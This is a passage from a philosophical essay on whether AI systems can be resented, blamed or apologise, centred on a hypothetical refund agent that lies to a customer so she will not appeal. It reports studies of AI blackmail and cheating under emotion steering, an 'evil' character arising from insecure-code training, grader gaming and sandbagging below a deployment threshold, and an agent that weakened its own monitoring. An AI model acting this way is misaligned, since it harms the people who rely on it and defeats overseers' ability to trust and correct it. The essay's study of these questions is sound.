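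Steering with these vectors changed the model's behavior. In one version of the blackmail test, an earlier snapshot of the model blackmailed the executive 22 percent of the time without steering. Strengthening "desperate" raised this to 72 percent, and strengthening "calm" reduced it to zero. In the impossible programming tasks, the model cheated about 5 percent of the time when "desperate" was strongly suppressed and about 70 percent of the time when it was strongly boosted.

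Sofroniew and colleagues call these states "functional emotions", meaning patterns of expression and behaviour modelled on those of people under the influence of an emotion. They do not claim that the model feels anything. They report two differences from human emotion that matter for resentment. First, the model uses the same representations for its own part in a conversation, for the user and for fictional characters, so an active "guilty" vector does not show that the model represents itself as guilty. Second, the representations mostly track whichever emotion is relevant to the next few words and do not seem to form a lasting state, whereas someone who feels guilty is normally still inclined to make amends the next day.

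However, Sofroniew and colleagues caution against giving too much weight to whether an emotion persists. A language model has access to everything earlier in the conversation, so it may be able to call up the relevant emotion when needed without storing it in between.

The psychologists Goldenberg and Gross (2026) reply in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* that even "functional emotions" claims too much. They hold that emotions have two functions, which are to interpret situations in a context-sensitive way and to reorganise how a creature processes information. Fear, for example, narrows attention, speeds up decisions and prepares the body to act. They find partial evidence of the first function in Claude, but argue that its emotion representations affect what it writes just as any other feature of the context does, without changing the structure of the computation. They also note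 that the same emotion produces varying patterns of activity in human brains, so a single stable pattern for fear looks to them more like the concept of fear than like fear itself.

Goldenberg and Gross do not require a body or conscious feeling for emotion. They think a group can be afraid, and that a language model would have emotions if its emotion-like states caused sustained changes in attention, speed and motivation. Vaidya (2024), in *Can machines have emotions?*, likewise rejects the common argument that machines cannot have emotions because they lack the capacity for feelings.

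So the experiments don't settle whether the model feels anything, or whether its states are emotions at all. Even if these states are emotions, desperation and calm, which produced the most striking results, are not reactive attitudes. A person lost at sea can be desperate without demanding anything of anyone or admitting any fault. To meet Smith and Vickers's condition, a system would need something like guilt that arose because it recognised that it had wronged Ana, and that led it to put things right. A "guilty" vector that also becomes active when the model writes about a guilty character in a story does not yet meet this condition.

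Dong An's *Artificial reactive attitudes* (2025) discusses reactive attitudes in the machine itself. Whether people may resent the machine is a separate question, but Smith and Vickers's account connects the two: the refund agent is a fitting target of Ana's resentment only if it could itself resent someone.

### Anger that people cannot drop

People may go on resenting AI systems whatever philosophers conclude about whether resentment is fitting. In *Autonomous Weapons and Reactive Attitudes*, Jens David Ohlin argues that people may be unable to shed their reactive attitudes towards autonomous weapons. As the weapons' behaviour becomes more complex, soldiers and policymakers may struggle to see them dispassionately. Civilians and enemy fighters may respond to them as free agents, with gratitude or resentment.

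Ohlin concludes that an army fighting insurgents should not rely on autonomous weapons to reduce resentment among the local population. Even if a machine decides calmly and precisely, the population may not resent it any less. This applies even though people often defend such weapons on the grounds that they would kill fewer bystanders.

This is a prediction about what people will feel, and the exemption argument is compatible with unfitting anger being natural. A practice-first reader of Strawson might give the prediction more weight, but Strawson's argument was about giving up the reactive attitudes altogether. People can find it hard to stop resenting one particular kind of thing even if it isn't a fitting target.

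Ohlin contrasts free agents with machines that are sophisticated but "ultimately deterministic". Strawson would consider this the wrong contrast, because he denied that determinism is a reason to exempt a human being from resentment. It therefore cannot exempt a weapon either. The weapon must be exempt because it lacks something, such as the ability to understand a complaint.

In *Rage Against the Machine* (Blog of the APA, 2023), the philosopher Elizabeth Cargile Williams doubts that anger at machines is irrational. Cargile Williams sets aside anger at machines that merely break down and focuses on cases involving the values a machine seems to express. Examples include a supermarket checkout that treats an honest shopper as a possible thief, and LinkedIn notifications that take a long time to turn off and leave the user feeling "manipulated and used". Some of this emotion is about the machine's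 designers, but Cargile Williams doubts that all of it is.

These responses go beyond the fear, pity and management that belong to the objective attitude. But they fall short of treating the machine as a person, because it cannot reason with the user or help shape the norms that bind them both. Cargile Williams therefore proposes a stance between the two. It allows personal involvement and moral appraisal, as when people respond to a work of art or a video game, but it does not treat the machine as responsible.

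Cargile Williams's account plausibly describes how many people feel about chatbots, and it doesn't contradict the exemption argument, since Cargile Williams agrees that present machines are not responsible. The account is weaker at explaining what the anger is correct about. It holds that a machine can communicate ill will even if it has none. Anger at the design of the checkout can be accurate, because the design does treat customers as suspects, but anger at the machine's contempt for customers would be mistaken if it feels none.

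### Betrayal and unreliability

Ana might say that the agent didn't just let her down, it betrayed her. Does this describe anything more than a faulty tool?

Resentment is not fitting in the honest-error variant of her case, in which the agent confused her claim with another customer's. Her complaint is the same kind as Tollon's about his phone. She should treat the agent like any unreliable tool, by double-checking what it tells her or no longer using it.

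In the original story, the agent sent the message because she would believe it and not appeal. It used her trust to make her lose the money. If the agent had only mixed up two files, which can happen to any customer and in either direction, asking again might well reveal the mistake. But if it deceives customers to keep payouts low, asking again may only produce another lie. Such deception will be most common where a customer has money to lose, so the agent's overall error rate doesn't show the risk of relying on it. An agent that was right 99 times out of 100 could still be lying in exactly those cases where the truth would cost the company money.

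Ana is therefore right that something used her trust against her, and calling the agent "unreliable" would understate what it did. She can know this without deciding whether the agent understands moral demands.

But someone who feels betrayed usually also thinks that someone owed them honesty. Ana can make that complaint against the agent only if people can hold it to a demand, which the exemption argument denies. She can more easily make it against the company, which invited her to rely on the agent and trained it to keep payouts low. If the agent had lied even though the company had forbidden it to and had taken every reasonable precaution, the agent would still have used her trust against her, but it would be much less clear whom she could accuse of betrayal.

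## Whether a deceiving AI system can show ill will, and what exactly would show it

The exemption argument leaves one kind of blame open. Even if it makes no sense to address a demand to Ana's refund agent, its lie might reveal something about it that deserves disapproval. In *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy*, Altehenger, Menges and Schulte (2024) argue that some current or near-future AI systems can be blameworthy in the attributability sense, because their behaviour can show a lack of good will.

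### Travis and Tesber

Travis drives a taxi and cares only about profit. He has learned that obeying traffic rules usually pays, but that breaking them can pay more when nobody is watching. One night, in a narrow lane, he sees a man lying in the road. He can't drive around the man, and stopping or turning back would take time. His passengers are deep in conversation and nobody will find out, so he runs the man over.

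Tesber is a self-driving taxi with the same goal, and it has learned the same things about traffic rules. It detects a man lying in the road and registers that nobody is watching. It infers that running him over is the most efficient way to maximise profit, and it runs him over.

Altehenger and colleagues assume that Travis is blameworthy because he is indifferent to moral considerations. Tesber looks just as indifferent, so anyone who wants to exempt it has to find a relevant difference. The obvious one would be that a machine "doesn't care" only metaphorically, as a storm doesn't care about the houses in its way, but Altehenger and colleagues try to show that Tesber's indifference is literal.

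They take their account of caring from *In Praise of Desire* (2014), by the philosophers Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder. On this account, to care about something is to desire it intrinsically, which means for its own sake and not as a means to something else. The argument then runs:

1. If an agent does something because it lacks an intrinsic desire for what is right or good, it shows a lack of good will and is blameworthy for what it did.
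2. Tesber can have intrinsic desires.
3. Tesber has no intrinsic desire to avoid killing people, which is part of what is right.
4. Tesber ran the man over because it lacks this desire.
5. So Tesber is blameworthy for running the man over.

An agent can also be blameworthy because it intrinsically desires something bad. Altehenger and colleagues imagine a combat drone whose only desire in battle is to kill people. They say such a drone would show ill will and not just a lack of good will.

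The argument that Tesber can have desires covers four theories of what a desire is. On the simplest, desiring something means being disposed to do whatever one believes will bring it about. Tesber tends to do whatever it represents as the best way to make money, and this tendency does not depend on a more basic one. A critic could say that Tesber's representations aren't beliefs because they play no part in producing speech, but by that standard infants and most animals have no beliefs either. Another theory identifies desires with states that have the function of causing such behaviour, and designers can give a machine states with functions.

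Arpaly and Schroeder think that desires belong to systems that learn from reward. Suppose Louis is dancing with Ella, steps back at the right moment and sees her smile. If seeing people smile tends to set off a signal in him that strengthens his tendency to repeat whatever he has just done, then he intrinsically desires that people smile at him. Many AI systems learn in this way. On the last theory, desires are dispositions to feel pleasure or displeasure. Altehenger and colleagues can say only that nobody knows which physical or functional properties feelings depend on, so nobody can rule out that machines have them. This gives no positive reason to think that Tesber has desires in this sense.

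The fourth premise needs defending because a missing desire is an odd kind of cause. It is sensible to say that crops failed because the rain didn't come. The crops also wouldn't have failed if aliens had brought eternal life to every creature on Earth, but it would be absurd to say that they failed because the aliens didn't do this. Arpaly and Schroeder explain the difference by saying that a missing cause has to make a difference in nearby possible worlds, which are roughly situations that could easily have come about. It could easily have rained. Similarly, a programmer could easily have given Tesber a desire to avoid killing people, or Tesber could have learned one, and then it would have stopped.

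This conclusion implies that people can fittingly judge Tesber ruthless and disapprove of what it did, but not that they can fittingly resent Tesber or that it deserves punishment. Altehenger and colleagues can therefore accept the exemption argument about resentment. But they disagree with Tollon, who holds that AI systems care about nothing and so exempts them from attributability too.

Many people will find even the weaker conclusion absurd. Altehenger and colleagues reply that the conclusion is much less strange once we separate it from punishment. They add that anyone who still rejects it must give up either this account of blameworthiness or some very influential theories of desire.

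The philosophers Hakli and Mäkelä object that robots can't be responsible because engineers give them their goals, which makes them like manipulated people. Altehenger and colleagues answer with the example of Travis, who might be ruthless because he grew up in an unfortunate environment or because evil neuroscientists interfered with him. Sanctioning him might then be unfair, but he would still be ruthless. Most people react to Robert Harris's childhood in the same way.

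### Applying the account to Ana's agent

Arpaly and Schroeder count telling the truth as part of what is right. If Ana's agent wanted low payouts and had no desire to be truthful or to treat her fairly, the lack of those desires would explain its lie, provided it could easily have had them. The customer-service benchmark described earlier suggests that it could, because some models of the same general kind stayed honest under an incentive that led others to lie.

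In the honest-error and false-record variants, an agent that cared deeply about the truth would have sent the same message, because it would have believed what it wrote. The agent in these variants may be as indifferent to Ana as the one in the original story, but its indifference doesn't explain what she read. Similarly, when Travis hits someone he could not have seen, he is still ruthless, but the accident doesn't express his ruthlessness. In the honest-error variant, however, the mistake does express some lack of care if an agent that cared about Ana would have checked whose refusal it was reading.

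The account is also harder to apply to a language model than to Tesber. Altehenger and colleagues imagine that Tesber keeps learning from reward as it drives, whereas a language model typically learns from reward during training and then runs with fixed weights, the numbers set during training. On Arpaly and Schroeder's theory, having a desire means having a reward system that responds in a certain way, so a refund agent that no longer learns may not have any intrinsic desires. On the simpler theory, desires are dispositions to act, so a lack of learning would not rule them out.

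### Whether concealment shows disregard

Nobody is watching in either taxi case, which affects what the killing reveals. If Travis would have stopped in front of a witness, then he had noticed the man and was able to stop. The risk of being caught could have made him stop, but the danger to the man did not.

Deliberate concealment is usually better evidence of disregard than the harm it conceals, because the harm alone leaves more room for innocent explanations. If Ana knew only that nobody had filed her claim, she might suppose that the form had failed or that the agent had misunderstood her. The false refusal makes those explanations much less likely. To send it for the reason in its log, the agent had to recognize that Ana might appeal and that the message would stop her, so it took her likely response into account only as an obstacle.

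Concealment doesn't prove ill will, though. People also conceal things to protect someone or to prepare a surprise. And an agent can be just as contemptuous openly, for example by telling Ana that it won't file her claim and that she can do nothing about it. An AI system might also learn to hide bad behaviour just because its trainers penalised whatever they could see. Its concealment would then show that it avoids detection, but not how much weight it gives to customers.

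The wording of the agent's log is also weaker evidence than it would be if a person had written it. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), which is about assessing consciousness in AI, points out that developers train language models to reproduce the patterns of human conversation. Their behaviour might therefore be imitation, an explanation we don't have to consider for an animal in pain. A callous line in the log might just copy the way schemers talk in novels.

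We could learn more if the company gave the agent many claims like Ana's and led it to expect that an auditor would read some of the conversations but not others. If the agent told the truth only when it expected the auditor, it was probably not being truthful out of concern for customers.

### Machines that plainly have no will

If intrinsic desires are so easy to have, we may have to condemn very simple machines by the same argument. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, describes the AI systems that people talk to as "quasi-agents" with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. A system has a quasi-desire if we can interpret its behaviour as showing a desire, whether or not it really has one. In a passage quoted in Congdon (2025), *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, Chalmers says such states are easy to have, because even a Roomba vacuum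 cleaner with a map behaves as if it wanted to cross the apartment. Suppose a Roomba shreds a child's drawing. It has no desire to spare drawings, but nobody would seriously call it inconsiderate.

Altehenger and colleagues discuss a similar objection about toddlers, dogs and rattlesnakes. They reply that biology prevents a toddler or a dog from having a desire as sophisticated as wanting to avoid killing people. There is no nearby possible world in which it has that desire, so the absence of the desire does not explain its behavior. They add that even if small children and some animals turned out to be blameworthy, this would matter less than it seems, because blameworthiness in their sense does not imply deserving harsh treatment. Their main reply also works for the Roomba, because a machine that could want to spare a child's drawing would have to be a very different machine.

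However, this reply makes blameworthiness depend on how easily an agent could have acquired the missing desire. For a machine, that depends partly on its engineers. Suppose a program learns to set insurance premiums to maximise profit, and its programmer would need only an afternoon to add a penalty for unfair prices. It seems to follow that the program is blameworthy for its greed.

Altehenger and colleagues could answer that the penalty would not give the program a desire for fairness, because Arpaly and Schroeder require the agent to conceive of what is right in the correct way. This seems to be the best answer, but it also raises the question of whether Tesber represents the man in the road as someone who will die or only as an obstacle of a certain size. If it represents only an obstacle, a programmer could not give it a desire to avoid killing people without first giving it the concept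 of killing. Ana's agent comes closer to meeting this requirement than Tesber, since a language model can at least explain what a lie is and why people object to being lied to.

### Sampling and commitment

Keshet (2026) argues in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* that language models are not the kind of thing that can be morally responsible. According to Keshet, responsibility requires an agent whose acts express commitments. Someone who deliberately deceives another person has committed to a course of action and can later defend or disown it, whereas someone who hurts another person during an epileptic seizure has made no such commitment.

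Keshet holds that commitment requires an agent to be able to regard its actions as its own and to have "intrinsic intentionality", meaning that its thoughts are about something for the agent itself. A thermometer's reading of 22 degrees is about the temperature only because people interpret it that way. If the reading is wrong, the thermometer is malfunctioning, but it isn't mistaken. Keshet thinks a language model's outputs are like the thermometer's reading.

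The title refers to how these models generate text. At each step, the model calculates a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word, and a sampling procedure picks one. The same prompt can therefore produce different answers, which may look like choosing between alternatives. Keshet replies that randomness does not make anyone the author of an action. Keshet also denies that models that reason step by step are authors of their actions, because they produce the steps by the same procedure and do not recognise reasons as reasons. Moral talk does not show commitment either, on Keshet's account. A model may say in one conversation that people ought to keep their promises and justify breaking them in another, and Keshet thinks it cannot reconcile the two.

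The point about randomness is correct, but it doesn't show that Ana's agent made no choice. Even if the company set the sampling procedure to always pick the most probable token, the agent could still lie to her. The lie looks like a choice because the agent had an aim and picked a message that served it. Describing the agent in terms of probabilities doesn't rule out a choice, just as describing Travis's neurons wouldn't show that he didn't choose to run the man over.

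Keshet also describes these models' training as learning to predict text. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) explains that developers now also reward models for succeeding at tasks with checkable results, such as mathematical proofs, and this seems to make the models inclined to pursue goals. There is also evidence of planning inside models. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) describes an experiment in which Claude had to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". A representation of the word "rabbit" became active before Claude began the second line and steered that line towards ending in "rabbit". Like an intention, the representation came before the action, guided it and brought about the result it represented.

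Keshet would answer that a state can play this role without meaning anything to the system that has it. That may be so, but Keshet takes no position on what intrinsic intentionality ultimately consists in, so it is hard to know what evidence would show that a machine has it. Keshet's argument is more convincing about accountability. An agent whose next conversation has no connection with this one can't remember lying to Ana, stand by the lie or take it back, as a person could.

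Altehenger and colleagues defend only attributability, so they don't need the agent to have commitments in this sense. But they do need it to have real desires, and if Keshet is right about intrinsic intentionality, it has none. The disagreement is therefore about whether a state that guides behaviour the way a desire does is itself a desire.

### Defining deception without settling what machines believe

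Berger (2026), in *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes*, tries to avoid this dispute. Berger introduces "g-beliefs" and "g-desires", which are any states that guide behaviour in the way beliefs and desires do. A system strategically deceives someone if:

- its behaviour causes that person to believe something false, or keeps the person from believing the truth;
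- it g-believes the truth of the matter;
- it g-desires the person's false belief or ignorance and g-believes that its behaviour will bring this about, and these states produce the behaviour.

Ana's agent meets these conditions in the original story if its internal states match its log. In both variants, it g-believes the company refused her claim, so it does not deceive her.

Berger contrasts this definition with two that don't rely on such inner states. Christian Tarsney counts a statement as deceptive if it tends to move people away from what they would believe with all the relevant information and enough time to think. By that standard, Ana receives a deceptive message even in the variants. Leonard Dung's definition is close to the one used here for Ana's case, because it requires that the system act as it does partly because the false belief serves its goals. But Dung counts anything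 useful for predicting the system's behaviour as a goal. Berger thinks definitions like these include simple and less dangerous kinds of deception and give researchers too little guidance on what to look for inside a model.

Berger accepts that even a thermostat has g-beliefs and g-desires, though their content is extremely limited. A thermostat cannot strategically deceive anyone because it has no g-beliefs or g-desires about what anyone believes. This requirement excludes simple machines more convincingly than a test of how easily someone could have built them differently.

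But an agent can deceive strategically without ill will. A poker program that models its opponents' beliefs may strategically deceive them when it bluffs, and it wrongs nobody. An agent that lies to a violent man about where his former partner lives would meet Berger's definition because it lied to protect her. To show that the agent that deceived her also disregarded her, Ana would need evidence that it gave her loss no weight when it acted, and for that she would have to return to something like Altehenger and colleagues' account. Keshet could accept Berger's definition and still insist that g-desires are not desires.

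### The weights, the conversation or the character

Tesber is one car, but it is harder to say what Ana's agent is, because the same model may be talking to thousands of customers at once and may behave quite differently from one conversation to the next.

Perhaps the only deceiver is a character that the model plays. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, argue that a language model has no beliefs or goals of its own, so it can't deliberately deceive anyone, but it can play a character who does. They illustrate this with a game of Twenty Questions. The model makes up answers that fit its earlier ones without having picked an object at the start, so if the player asks it to reveal the object a second time, it may name a different one.

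Shanahan and colleagues note that this changes if the model records its object in a hidden monologue. Ana's agent did something similar when it wrote down its reason for misleading her. Shanahan and colleagues were also discussing models that had not yet had the further training that turns them into products. They concede that the distinction between playing an agent and being one becomes "a little moot" once the model can affect the world. For example, an actor playing a pickpocket commits theft if he keeps the audience's wallets. Shanahan's *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024) adds that a longer lifetime and a lasting memory would narrow the gap between playing a character with desires and having desires.

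If the ill will is real, it may belong to the trained weights, which every conversation with the model shares. Ana could then close the chat and complain the next day to the same thing that lied to her. But those weights may also have produced honest answers for many other customers. Chalmers rejects this view partly because a model behaves too differently in different contexts to have one coherent set of beliefs and desires. Retraining makes the view even harder to apply. After a small adjustment we might say that the same model now behaves better, and after a large one that the deceiver is gone, but there is no obvious line between the two.

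Chalmers proposes instead that people talk to a "thread", a series of processing steps in which each step inherits the conversation so far. Beckmann and Butlin think the virtual instance is a better candidate. A virtual instance is one model running in one conversation, on whatever hardware. During the conversation, the model stores internal results and uses them later, which is how a plan like the one for "rabbit" can persist. A different model can't use these stored results, so it has to compute its own from the transcript.

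If Ana complains in a new chat, then on either view she is talking to something that has never dealt with her, and its apology is like one from the culprit's colleague. If she reopens the old chat after the company has retrained the model, then on Chalmers's view she is still talking to the one that deceived her, although its dispositions have changed. On Beckmann and Butlin's view, if the retraining has produced a different model, she is talking to something new that is reading the record of a lie it did not tell.

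The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks that the lasting conversational partner is an illusion, because too little connects the steps for anything to persist through even a single conversation. If he is right, whatever formed the plan to mislead Ana no longer existed when the message was finished. The "rabbit" experiment is evidence against his view, because it shows a plan carrying over from one step to the next. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) defends the opposite view, that the characters are real and that we can make sense of them as having minds.

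Beckmann and Butlin, who also take characters seriously, describe research in which GPT-4o sometimes gave malicious or deceptive answers to unrelated questions after training on 6,000 examples of insecure code, while versions trained on secure code did not. The narrow training seems to have brought out an "evil" character. In another study, researchers found an internal signal that tracks how much a model likes a task. The signal responded weakly to writing a phishing email when the model was in its usual helpful assistant character, but strongly when it was in the evil character. If what a model wants depends on which character is active, we can't say whether Ana's agent lacks a desire for honesty without specifying the character.

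A character could bear ill will, and that character might exist only within one conversation or in every conversation where the model adopts it. In the first case, if the agent turned deceitful halfway through, the assistant that greeted Ana was not the one that deceived her. In the second, Ana could find her deceiver again in a new chat, although it would not remember her. If retraining then suppressed the deceitful character and left an honest one, the successor would be innocent, even with the same name and friendly tone.

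Beckmann and Butlin discuss the objection that characters are more like personalities than individuals. The railroad worker Phineas Gage became impulsive and irreverent after an iron rod passed through his brain, but most people think he was still the same man. They reply that the continuity of Gage's body matters, and that a language model has nothing comparable.

They leave the choice open, and the best answer may depend on the kind of blame. Disapproval of a trait such as dishonesty fits a character best, because stable values are found in the character. Such disapproval can also be fitting after the deceiver no longer exists, as when people disapprove of a swindler who has died. A complaint that expects an answer has to be addressed to something that took part in the dealings with Ana, which favours the conversation as the target.

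None of these answers is enough when several systems share the work. Arbel and colleagues imagine a home assistant that makes seventeen copies of itself and consults other companies' models to speed up an internet connection. Three months later, the FBI finds that the home network has been connecting through a defence contractor's network. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody will say whose agent approved the connection. Suppose Ana's refund agent had divided its work in a similar way. One part knows that nobody filed her claim, but reports only that no payment is due. Another part, which is trying to keep payouts low, takes this to mean that the company refused the claim, and tells her so. No single part both knows the truth and wants her to believe something false, so by Berger's definition neither has deceived her, even though she reads the same message and loses the same 3,000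 euros.

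## What blame can achieve when its target is an AI system

People often blame for a purpose. A diner complains so that the restaurant will do better, and a friend's indignation shows a victim that somebody is on their side. Blaming Ana's refund agent might be worthwhile in this way even if philosophers never agree on whether it can bear her ill will. Altehenger and Menges (2024), in *The Point of Blaming AI Systems*, argue for this as follows:

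1. Blaming has several valuable functions, by which they mean simply its good effects.
2. If blaming a new kind of target would still serve enough of these functions, people have some reason to extend the practice to it.
3. Blaming AI systems would serve enough of them.
4. So people have some reason to blame AI systems.

Other considerations can outweigh this reason. The argument covers only AI systems that represent the world, have goals and act on both. Blame here can be anything from open anger to silent resentment to calmly unfriending someone on social media. Some of these responses make no demand of their target, so the exemption argument about resentment doesn't rule them out.

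### Retribution and changing behaviour

Altehenger and Menges discuss six functions of blame and reject the first, retribution, which is supposed to give the guilty what they deserve. They don't think it is good in itself for a guilty party to suffer. They also doubt that blame can harm current AI systems, which probably feel no pain and have no general desire to avoid disapproval.

They see no reason in principle why blame couldn't also change how an AI system behaves, as it does with people. A system could register complaints and pass them to a human supervisor who adjusts its priorities, or it could learn from the complaints directly. They think this might even work better than it does with people, because a person may accept a criticism and then give in to the same temptation, or may blame someone else, whereas a well-programmed system would do neither.

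Ana's agent may keep no memory of her. Her complaint will then help the next customer only if somebody at the company acts on it, and the company wanted low payouts in the first place.

Customers complain only about the lies they discover, so an agent that learns from complaints can reduce complaints either by telling the truth or by telling lies that are harder to detect. In the honest-error variant, the agent isn't trying to hide anything, so complaints are a better guide to what needs fixing. To teach a deceptive agent honesty, the company would have to check what the agent told customers, including those who never complained, against the claim records.

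Goetze (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, objects that retraining a system with penalties isn't blaming it. Goetze compares it to retraining a badly raised dog and assigns it to Strawson's objective attitude. This seems right, but Altehenger and Menges don't have to call the retraining blame. They only need Ana's blame to prompt it. However, a calm report of the same facts would prompt it just as well, so blame's function of prompting retraining gives her a reason to tell the company what happened but hardly any reason to be angry with the agent.

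### Moral conversation

When someone blames a friend for a cruel joke, they start a conversation about what the friend did. The friend can explain the joke, defend it or ask for forgiveness, and may come to see it from the blamer's point of view. Altehenger and Menges thought it implausible that anyone could have such a conversation with the AI systems of the time. Even the designers often couldn't tell why a system had reached a particular conclusion, and nobody can discuss whether an act was wrong with something that can't explain it. In a footnote, they add that language models like ChatGPT can't explain or justify their decisions either, and that it is unclear whether they can ask for forgiveness.

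The journal accepted their article in April 2023, and part of this doubt is now out of date. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, as Ana's agent did, and developers have begun to train models to report their own misconduct. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an experiment with a version of GPT-5 Thinking. After answering a user, the model is told to write a "confession", in which it lists the requirements its answer should have met and assesses whether it met them. A separate grader rewards the confession for honesty alone, and admissions do not lower the model's reward for the original answer. In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and then failed to admit it in only 4.4 percent of cases on average.

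Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, explain why confessions might work. Suppose that on a hard programming task, an honest attempt has a 10 percent chance of passing the tests and a trick has a 50 percent chance, so the trick earns more reward on average. A lie in the confession might also fool the grader half the time, but the model can easily show how it cheated, and the grader can easily check this. An honest confession therefore earns more reward on average as long as it convinces the grader more than half the time.

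In one experiment, the model had to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. It learned to print "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of other lengths, which fooled a grader that was bad at counting. The same grader judged the model's confessions, but these still became more accurate during training, until the model admitted nearly every failure.

Blame usually discourages admissions, because someone who admits a lie is penalised for it. If the results hold up in larger training runs, a company that wants to know when its agent lies may learn more by rewarding admissions than by penalising the lies the agent admits to.

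However, a confession of this kind is only part of a moral conversation. It goes to whoever requests it, in a fixed format, and lists which instructions the model broke. It need not address whether the model wronged anyone, and it can leave out the motive. In one test, the model learned that its developers would not deploy it if it scored above 50 percent. In some of its confessions, it admitted giving wrong answers but did not explicitly state that it had done so to stay below the limit. Ana's complaint is largely about motive, since a false message sent by mistake would have harmed her just as much.

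If Ana asks the agent directly, she has another reason for caution. It misled her to stop an appeal, and an explanation that placates her could serve the same purpose. The agent may also deny what it did, as ABC News reported of an OpenAI agent that had weakened its own monitoring. Ana should check the agent's account against the log and the claim records. She would have to do the same with a human liar, but she might also know the person's history or be able to question them over several weeks.

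Altehenger and Menges have a reply that doesn't depend on what AI systems can do. People discuss the wrongs of American slaveholders and German Nazis, even though they are dead and can't answer. These conversations help the living understand moral reasons and avoid repeating the wrongs. In the same way, Ana can discuss the agent's lie with other customers, a consumer organisation or the company. But those conversations would have a point even if nobody blamed the agent. The customers might mostly discuss the people at the company and why they rewarded low payouts.

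### Apology

Blame often aims at an apology, and chatbots apologise readily. *Chatbot apologies* (Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz, 2025) gives the example of a user who opened a conversation with Microsoft Copilot by complaining that one of its earlier answers was wrong and had cost the user 130 dollars. Copilot replied that it was really sorry and that "Your trust is important to me", before it had found out what the earlier question was.

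Magnus and colleagues compare chatbots' apologies to a bank's recorded apology for keeping callers on hold. The philosopher Nick Smith describes the opposite extreme, a categorical apology, in which someone accepts responsibility for a specific wrong, names the principle that made it wrong, regrets it without reservation, and commits to making amends and not doing it again. Few human apologies do all this, so a chatbot's failure to meet the ideal doesn't show that it can't apologise at all. Magnus and colleagues offer two further arguments that chatbots can't apologise.

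Magnus and colleagues' first argument concerns language. A person who says "I apologise" is performing an act rather than describing something, as a judge does when passing a verdict. An apology also requires attitudes about oneself, and a system doesn't acquire these by repeating first-person sentences from its training text. Their second argument concerns morality. An apology repairs a relationship only if the apologiser can answer for the past and make a credible commitment about the future. Magnus and colleagues hold that chatbots have no beliefs or intentions, can't make plans or sustain long relationships, and often lose everything when the user closes the chat. Chatbots also tend to apologise whenever someone complains, even if the complaint has no basis.

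Some philosophers think users can treat a chatbot's statements as if somebody were asserting them. This pretence is useful when the chatbot is reliable, because the user learns about the world. Magnus and colleagues argue that pretending a chatbot has apologised has no such use, since it only adds to a fantasy about the chatbot. But they allow that users could learn something from a chatbot's apologies if it apologised more profusely for graver mistakes and refused to apologise when it had done nothing wrong.

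The claim that chatbots have no beliefs or intentions is the weakest part of this case, because philosophers disagree about it, as they do about whether the self-driving taxi Tesber has desires. Magnus and colleagues also acknowledge that some chatbots now remember earlier conversations. Researchers can test their point about indiscriminate apology, which doesn't depend on either issue.

In *From Apology to Action*, Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents that apologise go on to behave better. They used the Prisoner's Dilemma, a two-player game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In the standard version of their experiment, two cooperators received 2 penalty points each and two defectors received 6 each. If only one player defected, the defector received none and the cooperator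 received 10.

The researchers told each agent how the previous round had supposedly gone. Each agent then decided whether to apologise, wrote a message of up to 30 words if it did, and chose a reason from a list that included remorse and repairing trust. Both agents saw each other's decisions before choosing their next move. The study covered four models, each playing against a copy of itself, and produced 8,640 records of such pairs. In 480 of these, an agent that apologised could also compensate the other agent by taking over some of its penalty points.

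The situation most like Ana's is when an agent defects against a partner that cooperated. The first two columns of figures show what happened next when the agent apologised and compensation was not available. The last two columns come from the trials in which compensation was available.

| Model | Apologising agent cooperated | Its partner cooperated | Agent paid compensation | Both cooperated after payment |
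|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73% | 76% | 14 of 30 trials | 3 of 14 |
| GPT-5.5 | 96% | 66% | 29 of 30 trials | 29 of 29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 46% | 8 of 30 trials | 8 of 8 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 48% | 21% | 30 of 30 trials | 1 of 30 |

After defecting alone, Claude cooperated 73 percent of the time if it apologised and 41 percent if it didn't, so its apology was some evidence of what it would do. GPT-5.5 and Gemini cooperated even more often, but they nearly always apologised in this situation, so a partner could have predicted their behaviour almost as well from each model's general record. After both players had defected, Mistral cooperated about 49 percent of the time if it apologised and 94 percent if it didn't. It also often apologised after its partner had exploited it, when it had nothing to apologise for.

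The agents' stated reasons didn't predict cooperation any better. When agents that had defected alone said their reason was to repair trust, both players cooperated in about 74 percent of Claude's cases and 23 percent of Mistral's. Compensation didn't guarantee good conduct either. After defecting alone, Mistral paid compensation in all 30 trials but defected again in 12 of them.

Some of these agents may have been confused rather than insincere, because they recommended the defecting option and called it cooperation. The agents also chose whether to apologise, so the study doesn't show that apologising changed anyone's behaviour. They were apologising for a move the researchers had assigned them, in a game with only one decision left, so a refund agent that had really misled a customer might behave differently.

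Magnus and colleagues would add that even perfect cooperation after an apology doesn't show a change of heart. But if Ana only wants to know whether it is safe to rely on the agent again, it is enough for her to know how often this model tells the truth after apologising. The results suggest that this rate differs greatly between models, and that she can't infer it from the wording of the apology.

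### Protest and signalling

People can blame someone as a form of protest, to put on record that they were treated unacceptably. Altehenger and Menges take this idea partly from Matthew Talbert, who thinks protest is largely for the protester and fellow sufferers. People can protest against a dictator who will never hear of it. Altehenger and Menges therefore think pedestrians can protest against a self-driving car that puts its passengers' speed above pedestrians' safety, whether or not the car understands.

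Protest matters particularly to people who have been deceived. The lie left a false account of events, in which the company considered Ana's claim and rejected it. If the company quietly sent her 3,000 euros, she would have her money, but the payment could be taken as goodwill towards a customer with no valid claim. By protesting, she insists that nobody ever considered her claim and that she had every reason to appeal.

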